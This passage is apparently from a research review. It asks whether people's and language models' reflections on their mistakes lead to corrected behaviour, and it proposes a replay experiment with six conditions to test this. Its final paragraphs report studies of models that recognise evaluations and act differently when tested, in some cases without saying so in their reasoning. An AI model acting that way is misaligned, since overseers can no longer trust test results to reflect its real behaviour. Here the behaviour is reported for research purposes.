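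These results also can't show that sustain talk causes worse outcomes, because Magill and colleagues mostly used raw correlations, which don't adjust for how much people drank or used drugs before the session. A heavy drinker probably has more to say in defense of drinking, and will probably drink more six months later regardless of what they say to a counselor.

Pace, Dembe and colleagues (2017), in *A multivariate meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process and outcome*, found the same pattern in 19 studies with 2,614 participants. Sustain talk predicted worse outcomes, and change talk was unrelated to them. The two meta-analyses cover the same field and probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

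Counselors also seem to have only a small influence on the balance between change talk and sustain talk. In the larger meta-analysis, counselors who used more of the recommended methods heard more change talk (a correlation of 0.55) but also more sustain talk (0.40). The share of their remarks that followed the method correlated only 0.11 with the share of change talk. If the method worked only by shifting this balance, the correlation between using it and later risk behavior would be about 0.11 × −0.16, or −0.02. Motivational interviewing has a small average benefit in trials, so much of that benefit probably comes from something else. This calculation is rough because it compares trained counselors with one another, not with people who don't use the method.

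### Do promises predict more than other statements?

One might expect a commitment such as "I will quit" to predict behavior better than a wish or a reason. An influential 2003 study by Amrhein and colleagues found that commitments made late in a session predicted who had responded to treatment 12 months later, but results since then have been less encouraging.

Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, describe a study of 54 recorded interviews with homeless adolescents who drank or used drugs. The adolescents' commitments were unrelated to what they did later. Giving reasons for changing was associated with less substance use a month later. Statements that they couldn't change or didn't want to were rare, at fewer than one every five minutes, but strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later.

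In *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language*, Llanes, Amastae and colleagues (2025) looked at how strongly people committed themselves. They interviewed 150 university students with mixed feelings about using cannabis, about a third of whom had never tried it. Raters scored each statement from −5 to +5. "I will probably quit" scored +2, and "There is no doubt about it; I will quit" scored +5.

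Two months later, 112 of the students reported how often they had used cannabis since. Once the researchers accounted for earlier use, the strength of students' commitments was almost unrelated to later use (a correlation of 0.03). How often students had used cannabis before the interview predicted their later use much better.

The researchers randomly assigned students to be interviewed face to face or by instant message. Stronger commitments tended to go with less cannabis use after face-to-face interviews and slightly more after typed ones. The difference between the two formats was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant on its own. The interviewers stayed neutral about whether students should cut down, so the study tests what people's words predict rather than whether motivational interviewing works as a treatment.

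Singla, Hollon and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, analyzed recordings of 50 men in Goa, India, who had received counseling for harmful drinking from trained lay counselors. Raters counted the men's statements for and against change in the second session, and other researchers asked the men about their drinking three months after they had joined the trial. Men who made more statements against change later drank more, even after the researchers accounted for how serious their drinking problem was at the start. Statements in favor of change did not predict drinking. The two counts were almost unrelated, so a man who gave many reasons to stop drinking might give just as many to continue.

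This analysis was small and exploratory. The researchers treated results as significant at p < 0.10, a looser standard than usual. They also chose 25 men who had recovered and 25 who hadn't, which can make a relationship look stronger than it is among patients in general.

In most of these studies, people reported their own behavior, and someone who has just promised to drink less may be reluctant to admit to drinking. Hogan, Catley and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, avoided this problem by using pill bottles that recorded when patients opened them. In one session, the 62 patients made an average of 46 statements in favor of taking their medicine properly and 16 against. Neither count, nor the balance between them, predicted whether patients took more of their doses on time in the week after the session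 than in the week before. On average, they took 76% on time before and 74% after. Hogan and colleagues suggest that taking medicine on time depends on more than motivation. With only one session and one week of follow-up, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

### Raising intentions changes behavior less than it changes intentions

What people say in counseling may not reflect what they intend to do. Psychologists have also measured intentions directly, by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I intend to exercise five times a week." *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behavior across 465 studies. In the 239 studies that accounted for past behavior, the correlation was 0.22. So intentions predict behavior partly because people intend to keep doing what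 they already do.

Experiments can show more about cause. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group, succeeded in strengthening the treated group's intentions, and then measured behavior. They expressed each effect as:

d = (average in the treated group − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

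The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36. If scores are normally distributed, the average treated person would have stronger intentions than about 75% of the comparison group but better behavior than only about 64% (calculated). Conner and Norman describe two later reviews, by Rhodes and Dickau and by McDermott and colleagues, that found a similar gap.

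| Experiments | Number | Effect on intentions (d) | Effect on behavior (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, intentions rose | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Webb and Sheeran, intentions barely rose | 15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, exercise | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, exercise or diet | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The treatments in the second row changed behavior somewhat while barely affecting intentions. They may, for example, have made people more confident or taught them a useful skill. The successful experiments raised intentions by 0.59 more than those treatments did, but changed behavior by only 0.16 more. This suggests that the 0.36 overstates the effect of intentions, although the comparison doesn't give an exact estimate of that effect because the two sets of experiments probably differed in other ways.

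Intentions still seem to matter. Experiments that strengthened people's intentions more also tended to change their behavior more, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects. Intentions predict behavior best when they stay stable. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among people with unstable ones.

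### What a specific plan adds

People can intend to do something and then forget, miss the moment or not know how to start. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, addresses these problems by tying an action to a situation. For example, the goal "I will exercise more" could become "If it is Monday and I have finished work, then I will go straight to the pool", which specifies when, where and how to exercise.

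Gollwitzer and Oettingen say such a plan strongly links the situation to the response, so that the situation itself prompts the action. They report a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which forming these plans helped people reach their goals, with an effect size of 0.65. Raising intentions has a smaller effect on behavior, but the two effects were measured in different experiments with different goals, so comparing them doesn't show that planning works better than motivation. The plans seem to help most when people already want to reach the goal and rehearse the plan.

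The difference between a goal and a plan also applies to what people write about their mistakes. "If I rename a function, I will search the whole project first" specifies when to act differently and what to do, while "I was careless and will take more care" specifies neither. The plan would probably be more useful to a model too, because software could retrieve the note when that situation arises and the model would have a specific action to take. But a model doesn't form habits from a plan as a person might, so we can't tell from the human results how much it would help.

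### Knowing without doing after brain injury

Some people with frontal lobe damage perform well in interviews and tests but have serious trouble in everyday life. They may describe a sensible way to carry out a task and then fail to carry it out, even though they understand the instructions and can make the necessary movements. Clinicians call this the frontal lobe paradox, or the knowing-doing dissociation.

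*The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the well-known case of EVR, an accountant who had parts of both frontal lobes surgically removed. Afterwards he still had an IQ above 130 and scored highly on tests of planning and control, such as verbal fluency. But he could no longer do his job properly or organize his life, and even fairly simple tasks took him hours.

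In the UK, professionals often rely on conversation to assess whether people can make their own decisions and look after themselves. A patient who speaks well may seem much more capable than they are and lose support they need. Relatives who see the patient at home may give a very different account.

However, the evidence is thin. Newstead and colleagues screened more than 20,000 search results and found only 28 relevant documents, including news articles and a briefing for members of parliament. Seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000. Nearly half of the academic texts published since 2000 were position papers, which mostly cited the same few old cases. Some cited earlier position papers as evidence, including ones by the same authors.

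Newstead and colleagues don't deny that the problem exists, but a handful of striking cases can't show how common it is or which injuries cause it. EVR's case, as they summarize it, shows high test scores alongside poor performance in daily life, which isn't quite the same as describing the right action and then failing to take it. The gap could arise because a test has clear rules and someone to say when to start, while running a household or a business has neither. On this explanation, EVR did badly in daily life because he had lost abilities the tests didn't measure, not because he failed to act on something he knew.

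### Remembering a rule and not following it

Researchers can more easily separate knowing a rule from following it when they test both on the same rule. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues did this in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), a study of goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but don't follow it. Goal neglect is typical of patients with major frontal lobe damage, but the 88 volunteers in this study came from the general population.

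Each volunteer did two computer tasks, one with pictures of animals and one with colored shapes. Each task had five rules about which key to press for which kind of display. Before starting, the volunteers had to say how they would respond to each kind, and the researchers corrected them until every answer was right. The volunteers then had about two seconds to respond to each display, and at the end the researchers asked them about the rules again.

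Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if a volunteer got fewer than a quarter of its displays right. Volunteers neglected 28% of the rules, but in 65% of these cases they could still state the rule correctly afterwards. So in about 18% of all cases (calculated from these two figures), volunteers neglected a rule that they could still state.

The time limit may explain some of these failures, since a person might know what to do but be unable to do it in two seconds. It doesn't easily explain the same group's earlier finding that people neglected a rule more often when the instructions contained more rules, even when they knew the additional rules wouldn't apply to the displays they were about to see. Duncan and colleagues think that people must turn instructions into a kind of mental program before acting on them, and that parts of a complicated program can be lost even though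 people still remember the words.

Volunteers with higher scores on a test of reasoning with unfamiliar problems neglected fewer rules. The scores had a correlation of 0.57 with performance on the rules, and this stayed the same when the researchers left out the rules that each volunteer had described wrongly at the end. Following new rules therefore seems to involve more than remembering them.

This is better evidence of knowing without doing than the old case studies, and it concerns ordinary people. It also resembles the result of Jiang and colleagues, whose models often failed to use correct feedback that was still in their input. The causes may be quite different, but in both cases a test of whether the information was available would have been a misleading guide to later behavior.

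### Recognizing an illness

Many people with psychosis, who may hear voices or hold false beliefs, don't recognize that they are ill. Psychiatrists call this a lack of insight, and they have long debated whether gaining insight helps patients or makes them depressed.

*Changes in insight and outcome over the early course of first-episode psychosis* (Lopez-Morinigo, Diaz-Caneja and colleagues, 2026) reports on 443 patients from the European OPTiMiSE trial. All received the same antipsychotic drug for four weeks. Clinicians rated their insight from 1 to 7, and the average rose from 4.4 to 5.1.

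| | Better insight at the start | Improvement in insight over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Remission of psychosis at week 4 | More likely | More likely |
| Severity of illness at week 4 | No clear relationship | Lower |
| Everyday functioning at week 4 | No clear relationship | Better |
| Depression at week 4 | Worse | No clear relationship |
| Patients' own sense of wellbeing at week 4 | Worse | No clear relationship |

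Each additional point of insight at the start, and each point gained, roughly doubled the odds of remission. The other relationships were much weaker. Improvement in insight accounted for only 3% of the variation in severity and 1% in functioning, while insight at the start accounted for about 5% of the variation in depression.

Gaining insight wasn't associated with more depression, which is reassuring. But the study doesn't show that gaining insight made patients better. Insight and psychosis improved over the same four weeks, and a drug that weakens a false belief will also make it easier for the patient to recognize it as false. Clinicians also used the same scale to rate insight and remission, so the two ratings weren't independent.

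The link between early insight and depression also has more than one possible explanation. Realizing that one has a serious mental illness could be demoralizing, or people who are already depressed may be more inclined to accept that something is wrong with them. The analysis adjusted for the severity of psychosis, but its list of adjustments doesn't include depression at the start. To find out whether insight has these effects, researchers would need to raise it in some patients and not others. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues note that no treatment for raising insight has been established yet, although therapies that teach patients to examine their own thinking have had promising results.

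Many patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder know that their fears are exaggerated. Someone may wash their hands for hours while accepting that the washing is pointless. In exposure treatment, patients face the situations they fear without carrying out their rituals. *Concentrated ERP for Patients With Difficult-to-Treat OCD* (Tjelle, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) followed 163 patients through four days of this treatment and for a year afterwards. Each had previously received exposure treatment that failed or stopped working.

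Before treatment, clinicians rated 58% of these patients as having excellent insight, meaning fully rational about their obsessions, and another 26% as having good insight. Even so, the patients had had the disorder for an average of 16 years. Their insight was unrelated to the severity of the disorder, and it did not predict severity right after treatment or three months later. After a year, however, patients who had started with poorer insight had somewhat worse symptoms.

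As in the psychosis trial, patients whose insight improved during treatment tended to have milder symptoms afterwards. But over the following year, average insight and symptom scores diverged. Higher scores mean poorer insight and more severe symptoms.

| | Before treatment | After treatment | 3 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the disorder (0 to 40) | 27.0 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
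| Lack of insight (0 to 4) | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Within a year, patients had lost about three-quarters of their average gain in insight but only about 13% of their improvement in symptoms (calculated). So on average, they didn't need to keep the insight they had gained to stay better. However, their insight had little room to improve, and a single question measures it only crudely. Almost none of the patients began treatment convinced that their fears were justified, so the result may be different for patients who do.

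## How can an experiment separate fluent reflection from correction?

A language model's output depends on its weights and the text in its input, so an experimenter can save the input from just after a failure and run the model from that point as often as they like, with a different diagnosis, or none, each time. Clinical researchers can't replay a patient's week without the insight the patient gained.

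This avoids a problem with the dismantling trials, which compared different patients and couldn't control how much insight each one gained. A replay uses the same failures in every condition, so each condition has the same mix of easy and hard problems. An experimenter can also remove a diagnosis completely by deleting it, because the model keeps nothing from the run in which it wrote the diagnosis, but can't make a patient forget what a therapist has said.

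Researchers have already used most parts of such an experiment. They have had models retry without a diagnosis, given them diagnoses of other errors, and scored critiques by the corrections that follow. The full design below, with six conditions and three separate scores, is a proposal, as is the new version of Lee's authorship task at the end.

### What has to stay the same

In the renaming example, the experimenter would save the conversation up to the failing tests, make six copies, add a different text to each and let the model continue. Everything else has to match, including the instructions, the model version, and the position and label of the added text. A model's output is partly random, so the experimenter would need to run each copy several times.

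An experiment should compare runs on the same problem, because hard problems cause both more reflection and more mistakes. In *ReflCtrl* (2025), a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was right less often on math problems when it reflected more. To control for difficulty, the researchers steered the model to reflect more or less on the same question.

Small differences in presentation can also have large effects. In their study of role labels, Chen and colleagues checked by computer that the planted false claim was identical, character for character, in every condition. Even so, repeating the claim in plain square brackets, with no role label, doubled how often Qwen2.5-72B flagged it. The memory label raised the flagging rate by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on which of five wordings was used to ask the model to check the reasoning. These figures come from only 30 problems, but they show how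 easily a researcher could mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of content.

*Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, tests ten wordings of a request to look at the image again. It also replaces the request with a neutral sentence, "Let me continue the reasoning," and leaves everything else unchanged. The neutral sentence helps separate the effect of asking the model to reflect from the effect of having it write more.

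Even a perfect replay would leave differences between models and patients. Developers train chat models partly on people's preferences between responses, which may reward contrite language whether or not behavior changes afterwards. It therefore makes sense to treat contrition as part of fluency, and a model's apology as weak evidence of anything else. Patients also remember an insight the following week without help, while a model's diagnosis has an effect only if software includes it in the model's input. A replay can show what effect a diagnosis has when it is in the input, but not whether it would be there in ordinary use.

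### Three separate scores

One group of raters would judge how fluent the diagnosis sounds, without seeing the task or the outcome. Another group would judge its accuracy by comparing it with the known cause of the error, without seeing what the model did next. A program could often score the later behavior, for example by running tests.

The diagnosis and the second attempt need separate raters because someone who knows that the second attempt succeeded may find the diagnosis more convincing. Clinicians' ratings of insight carry the same risk. Good writing can also make a false explanation seem true. Turning each diagnosis into a plain list of claims before anyone scores its accuracy can reduce this problem. The list would include "I searched only the source folder" but not "I deeply regret my carelessness."

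Raters can score the accuracy of a diagnosis only if someone knows what caused the error. In the renaming example, the record of the session shows which folders the model searched, but not whether it was careless. For other errors, the experimenter can change the supposed cause and replay the task. If the model blames an ambiguous word in the instructions, replacing that word should make the error less common if the model is right. The experimenter can also plant an error so that its cause is certain, but models seem to recover from planted errors more easily than from their own.

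*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) came close to separating fluent reflection from correction. In its experiments on writing tasks, one model criticized a draft and another revised it. An AI judge rated each critique without seeing the revision. A separate rating measured how closely the revision followed the critique, and a standard evaluator scored how much the text had improved.

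Larger critics wrote critiques that the judge rated more highly, but the revisions hardly improved on average. When a larger model revised the text using the same critiques, it followed them more closely and improved the text more. So a critique's apparent quality poorly predicted how much it would help a particular model.

However, the quality rating combined fluency with accuracy, because it covered both how specific a critique was and whether it was valid. When a story is merely dull, there is also no known cause to check the critique against. The rating of whether the model followed the critique would be useful in other experiments, because it distinguishes a model that ignored a good diagnosis from one that followed a bad one.

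Kim and colleagues also trained three critics, each with 8 billion parameters, using different rewards. The table shows how much an 8-billion-parameter model's drafts improved with each critic's help. Before critique, the drafts scored 72.3 points.

| Critic | Improvement in the draft |
|---|---|
| Much larger model, no special training | +1.49 |
| Rewarded for critiques that looked good | +1.90 |
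| Rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| Rewarded for critiques that were valid, followed and effective | +2.78 |

Rewarding critiques for looking good produced a more useful critic than the large untrained model, but a less useful one than either of the other two rewards did.

### Grading critiques by the corrections they produce

Several benchmarks now grade a critique by what happens when a model acts on it. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can be better than checking the critique's verdict, because a model can correctly call a solution wrong and still give a useless explanation. An earlier benchmark, CriticBench, treated a critique as good if it correctly judged whether a solution was right. Human raters found that 81.3% of a set of critiques had the correct verdict, but about a third of those were of low quality (calculated).

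In RealCritic, a model criticizes a solution and writes a corrected one, and only the corrected solution is scored. In one test, the solutions came from other models and about half of them were right, so a model that left them all unchanged would score about 50%. The six models that Tang and colleagues tested beat this by an average of 5 to 16 points.

But 50% is probably the wrong baseline, because a model could also ignore the solution it was given and solve the problem itself. The paper reports how well each model solved the problems itself, but doesn't use those scores as the baseline for this test.

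| | Solving from scratch | After criticizing another model's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |

Four of the six models did no better than when they worked alone, and three of them did clearly worse. Tang and colleagues used the wording of the prompt and a check afterwards to try to stop models from simply writing new solutions. But the study had no retry condition, so we can't tell from the scores how much the critiques contributed.

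o1-mini was also the only model whose average score rose when it criticized its own solutions, by 3.3 points. Its first scores look suspiciously low on some tests. On ARC, a set of science questions, it got 68.1% right at first, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o, and then rose to 87.5%. Some of that gain may come from fixing the format of its answers.

Having a different model make the revision partly solves this problem, because the critic can't raise its score by solving the task itself unless it puts the solution in the critique. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses this design with 2,500 test prompts, and *EnGRICH* (2026) uses it with two fixed models on math, programming and general requests. But *EnGRICH* compares a direct answer with a procedure that samples several answers, selects among them and edits, so the measured gain includes any benefit from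 having several answers to choose from.

RefineBench (Lee et al.) points out that critique benchmarks mostly judge a critique by the revision that follows it. That is reasonable for choosing a critic, but it can't show whether accurate diagnoses lead to correction, because an accurate diagnosis that doesn't lead to a successful revision is counted as a bad critique. An experiment has to score the accuracy of the diagnosis separately from the revision.

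### Six conditions and what they measure

In every condition, the model would learn that its first attempt had failed. The table shows what else it would receive.

| Condition | Text before the second attempt | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry only | Nothing more | – | – |
| Neutral text | Unrelated text, as long as the diagnosis | Retry only | The effect of extra text |
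| Sham diagnosis | A fluent diagnosis of a different error | Neutral text | The effect of sounding like a diagnosis, plus any harm from wrong content |
| Own diagnosis | The model's diagnosis of this error | Sham diagnosis | The effect of what the diagnosis says |
| Another model's diagnosis | A second model's diagnosis of this error | Own diagnosis | Whether a different author does better |
| Verified diagnosis | The known cause of this error | Own diagnosis | How much a more accurate diagnosis would help |

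The total benefit of the model's own diagnosis is then the sum of three differences:

own − retry = (neutral − retry) + (sham − neutral) + (own − sham)

Kim and colleagues used four similar conditions. They kept the drafts, the revising model and the evaluator the same and changed only the critique.

| Critique | Improvement in the draft |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic | +1.01 |
| Written for a different draft | +0.55 |
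| Written for this draft | +2.78 |

This is good evidence that the content of a critique can matter. The right critique did 2.23 points better than one written for a different draft and 1.81 points better than no critique. Because the wrong critique did slightly worse than none, some of the 2.23-point gap may be harm it caused. The critiques came from a specially trained critic, not from the model that wrote the drafts, so this wasn't a test of self-diagnosis.

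Liu and colleagues trained a model to answer without a reflection by imitating its own behavior with one. The model scored 73.3% on the 2024 AIME math competition when the training reflections matched the problems, and 66.5% when they were swapped for length-matched reflections from other problems. It scored 65.8% when trained with no reflections, 67.8% with a fixed list of general advice, and 71.5% with reflections written by a larger model.

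This may be weaker evidence for specific, self-written diagnoses than it looks. One example of a matched reflection in the paper calculates the area of a triangle and gives the answer, so it is a worked solution. Some reflections also followed successful attempts, when there was no error to diagnose. Shuffling the sentences or bullet points of matched reflections lowered the score to 66.8%, which is hard to explain if the model was learning from the information in them.

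A sham diagnosis needs to be chosen carefully because irrelevant text can itself make a model perform worse. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted unhelpful text, including empty rambling and solutions to unrelated questions, into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked, most of the models recognized both kinds as unhelpful. But their scores fell when the same text appeared in their own reasoning, and they often carried on with the unrelated question. Larger models had more trouble than smaller ones recovering from short irrelevant passages.

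The rambling contained no information about any problem and still lowered scores, so text meant to be neutral may also affect performance, and the design needs a plain retry as well. Putting the added text in a separate message would also be safer than inserting it in the middle of the model's reasoning, where the model is likely to continue from it.

A sham diagnosis can also be right by accident. Most failures in the trick-question study by Weatherhead and colleagues were of a few common kinds, so a diagnosis taken from a random failure would often have fitted another. Experimenters could take the sham from a different kind of error and have raters confirm that it doesn't apply. They could also add a second sham that mentions the right files or numbers but gives a wrong cause for the same failure. This would show whether restating the details of the problem is enough to help.

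The closest figures for another model's diagnosis and a verified diagnosis come from older models. *CriticEval* (2024) had two models revise responses using feedback from three sources. The table shows the scores for their corrections on tasks with objective answers.

| Source of feedback | Revised by InternLM2-20B | Revised by Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.2 | 5.3 |
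| People | 50.5 | 42.3 |

Llama did better with the other model's feedback than with its own, and both models did far better with feedback from people. But the human feedback may have given away parts of the answers. A verified diagnosis should name the cause of the error without supplying the correction, or the experiment will measure how well the model copies the correction.

An experiment is more useful if it also measures how well the model does when it has the answer. Renze and Guven included a condition in which the reflections still contained the correct answer. GPT-4 corrected 86% of its failures in that condition, but Llama 2 7B corrected only 28% (calculated). If a model often fails even when given the answer, its failure to use a verified diagnosis doesn't show that the diagnosis was bad.

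### A worked example

Suppose a model fails 200 problems and retries each of them under four of the conditions. These numbers are invented.

| Condition | Problems fixed | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Retry only | 50 | 25% |
| Sham diagnosis | 54 | 27% |
| Own diagnosis | 62 | 31% |
| Verified diagnosis | 90 | 45% |

The model's diagnoses add 12 repairs, or 6 percentage points, to what retrying alone achieves. Without a retry condition, an experimenter would credit the diagnoses with all 62 repairs. A sham diagnosis provides 2 of the 6 points, so only 4 depend on the diagnosis's content. Those 4 points amount to eight problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a real experiment of this size.

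The verified diagnosis adds another 14 points, so this model would gain more from better diagnoses than from its own. But it still fails 110 problems when given the verified diagnosis, which means a wrong diagnosis isn't the only obstacle.

Suppose raters who don't know the outcomes judge the model's own diagnoses accurate for 80 of the problems and inaccurate for the other 120. The model also retried the same problems without a diagnosis, so the experimenter can look up how many in each group it solved on those retries.

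| | Fixed with retry only | Fixed with own diagnosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate diagnosis (80 problems) | 30 (37.5%) | 36 (45.0%) | +7.5 points |
| Inaccurate diagnosis (120 problems) | 20 (16.7%) | 26 (21.7%) | +5.0 points |
| Gap between the groups | 20.8 points | 23.3 points | 2.5 points |

When the model has its own diagnosis, it fixes 45% of the problems it diagnosed accurately and about 22% of the others. Most of this 23-point gap exists because the accurately diagnosed problems are easier to fix. When the model has no diagnosis at all, the gap is still almost 21 points.

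The accuracy of a diagnosis is still a useful predictor of repair here, but it matters much less as a cause. Accurate diagnoses raise the repair rate by 7.5 points and inaccurate ones raise it by 5, and half of the 12 additional repairs follow wrong diagnoses. Perhaps writing any diagnosis leads the model to work through the problem again. Splitting the sham results into the same two groups would help test this, because a sham has the form of a diagnosis but contains no information about the problem.

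The experimenter could analyze fluency in the same way, by comparing problems with more and less fluent diagnoses under both conditions. If the gap is just as large when the model only retries, fluent diagnoses are only a sign of easier problems. The experimenter could also compare fluent and plain diagnoses that are equally accurate, since fluent diagnoses may often be accurate too.

### Testing the authorship task in one session

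The study in which models matched exam answers to writers of different ages couldn't test whether explaining a mistake changed a model's later behavior. Lee suggests revealing the correct matches, then showing the model the same texts in a new order within the same session. But the correct matches would still be in the model's input, so it could copy them.

A better test would use three new texts by three new writers. The experimenter would save the session just after the reveal and continue it under each of the six conditions. In the retry condition, the model would see the correct matches and go straight to the new texts without writing an explanation. This baseline is essential because the model can learn from the reveal alone. For example, a model that learns that a 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer may become more careful about using formality as a clue, even if it never explains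 its mistake.

The sham diagnosis given to the model could be a fluent explanation of an unrelated error, such as a mistake in arithmetic. The verified diagnosis would describe the cue that misled the model, without mentioning the new texts.

The experimenter could test what caused the model's error by editing the original texts and rerunning the first round. If correcting the grammatical slip named in DeepSeek V4's diagnosis doesn't change which writer it chooses, that part of the diagnosis is probably wrong, however frank it sounds. Formality was at least part of the cause if making the 17-year-old's answer less formal changes the choice.

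Half of the new sets should fit the model's stereotype, with the oldest person writing most formally, and the other half should break it. If the youngest person always wrote most formally, a model could score well by learning the opposite mistake, that formal writers are young. A model that has corrected its error should do better on the sets that break the stereotype and no worse on the sets that fit it.

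## How should later change be measured and analyzed?

Fixing a missed file a minute after the mistake is a much easier test for an assistant than searching the whole project a week later. Comparing the six conditions at these two points may give different results, so an experimenter needs a series of tests, starting with the easiest.

### A series of harder tests

| Test | In the renaming example | What success shows |
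|---|---|---|
| The same task again | The model renames the same function in a restored copy of the project | It can fix this case, perhaps using a fact it noted |
| A new task with the same fault | It renames another function in another project | The lesson applies beyond one case while the diagnosis is in the input |
| The same, after unrelated work | It does ten other jobs first | The diagnosis still has an effect when a lot of other text follows it |
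| A new session with stored notes | Software adds a saved note to the input | The note is useful, and the software and model make use of it |
| A new session without notes | The input contains only the new request | There should be no effect, so a difference suggests a fault in the experiment |
| After further training | A retrained model gets the request without notes | The training changed the model's general behavior |

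At each step, the comparison is with runs that had a sham diagnosis or none. Later tasks may simply be easier.

Researchers could adapt much of the test design from *BenchTrace*, in which Huang and colleagues tested agents on the same episode, on another episode of the same subtask and on a different subtask, after 1, 5 or 10 episodes of experience. They also scored avoidance and progress separately, which is worth copying because methods in the text games differed by about 14 points in avoidance but only 2 in average progress.

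When a model with stored notes fails, the failure is harder to interpret because the software may not have retrieved the relevant note. The experimenter can check the log and repeat the task with the note added by hand.

The session without notes is a negative control, so writing a diagnosis should have no effect there. If models that wrote one still do better, they may have left a note in the project folder, or a memory feature may still be on. Chance also produces differences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compared pairs of samples from the same model under the same settings and found that they typically differed by about 3 percentage points on questions about seeking extra resources or power. Results for an unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so all the conditions should run on the same server.

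After training, researchers should compare the model with a second copy that had the same amount of training on the same problems, but with sham diagnoses. Kaplan used a similar control when training models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The baseline was a copy trained only on correct advice, because any further training can change a model's behavior.

That study also found that the size of a measured change can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. After training on data that was three-quarters harmful, Qwen3.5-9B declined extra resources or power 30.4 points less often than the baseline with reasoning switched off, but only 1.2 points less often with reasoning on, a difference well within chance. Researchers should therefore test a model trained on diagnoses both with and without reasoning.

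Training can have side effects too. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), one contrast between training sets made a difference of 9 to 14 points in how often models stopped after being told they were wrong. Another made a difference of 8 to 14 points in their accuracy in social reasoning.

### Tasks where the old mistake is the right choice

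A model can also overcorrect. If it decides to always search the whole project, it might rename a function in a library that other people maintain, and break the library. Some test items should therefore call for the behavior that the model diagnosed as a fault. For example, the user could ask for a change in the source folder only.

The importance of overcorrection depends on s, the share of future tasks to which the lesson applies:

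net change = (s × gain where the lesson applies) − ((1 − s) × loss where it doesn't)

Suppose a diagnosis raises a model's success rate from 60% to 80% on tasks where the lesson applies and lowers it from 95% to 80% on tasks where it doesn't. The model does better overall only if the lesson applies to more than about 43% of its tasks. A test that includes only tasks where the lesson applies would show the 20-point gain but not the 15-point loss.

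### The effect of being asked

Asking a model for a diagnosis may change its behavior, whatever it answers. Psychologists who study this in people call it the question-behavior effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner et al., 2015) describes a study in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the reported exercise rate two months later from 14% to 26%. Across 116 published tests, asking people about their intentions or predictions had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviors.

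Asking people questions may have close to zero effect on their health behavior. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials with more than 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06. The average was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04) in the six preregistered trials and 0.09 in the other 37.

With a model, the question becomes part of the input, so it can directly affect what the model does next. Asking "What went wrong?" also reveals that something did, so all six conditions include that information. To measure any remaining effect of the question, the experimenter could add a condition in which the model receives it but moves to the next task without answering.

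A request to reflect might also lead a model to recognize that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They can therefore recognize tests when asked, but the result doesn't show how often they do so unprompted. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions, which concern a model's own thinking, eliminated test awareness in its scenarios. If that holds more widely, the conditions that ask for a diagnosis will look more like tests than the plain retry does. A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested would then seem to have benefited from its diagnosis.

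A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by the activations of six models, but at least 93.9% of the models' responses to test prompts showed no sign that the model recognized a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to add certain labels to their code more often during tests. After the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, one model still added the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests than in ordinary use, and the other 65 points more often.

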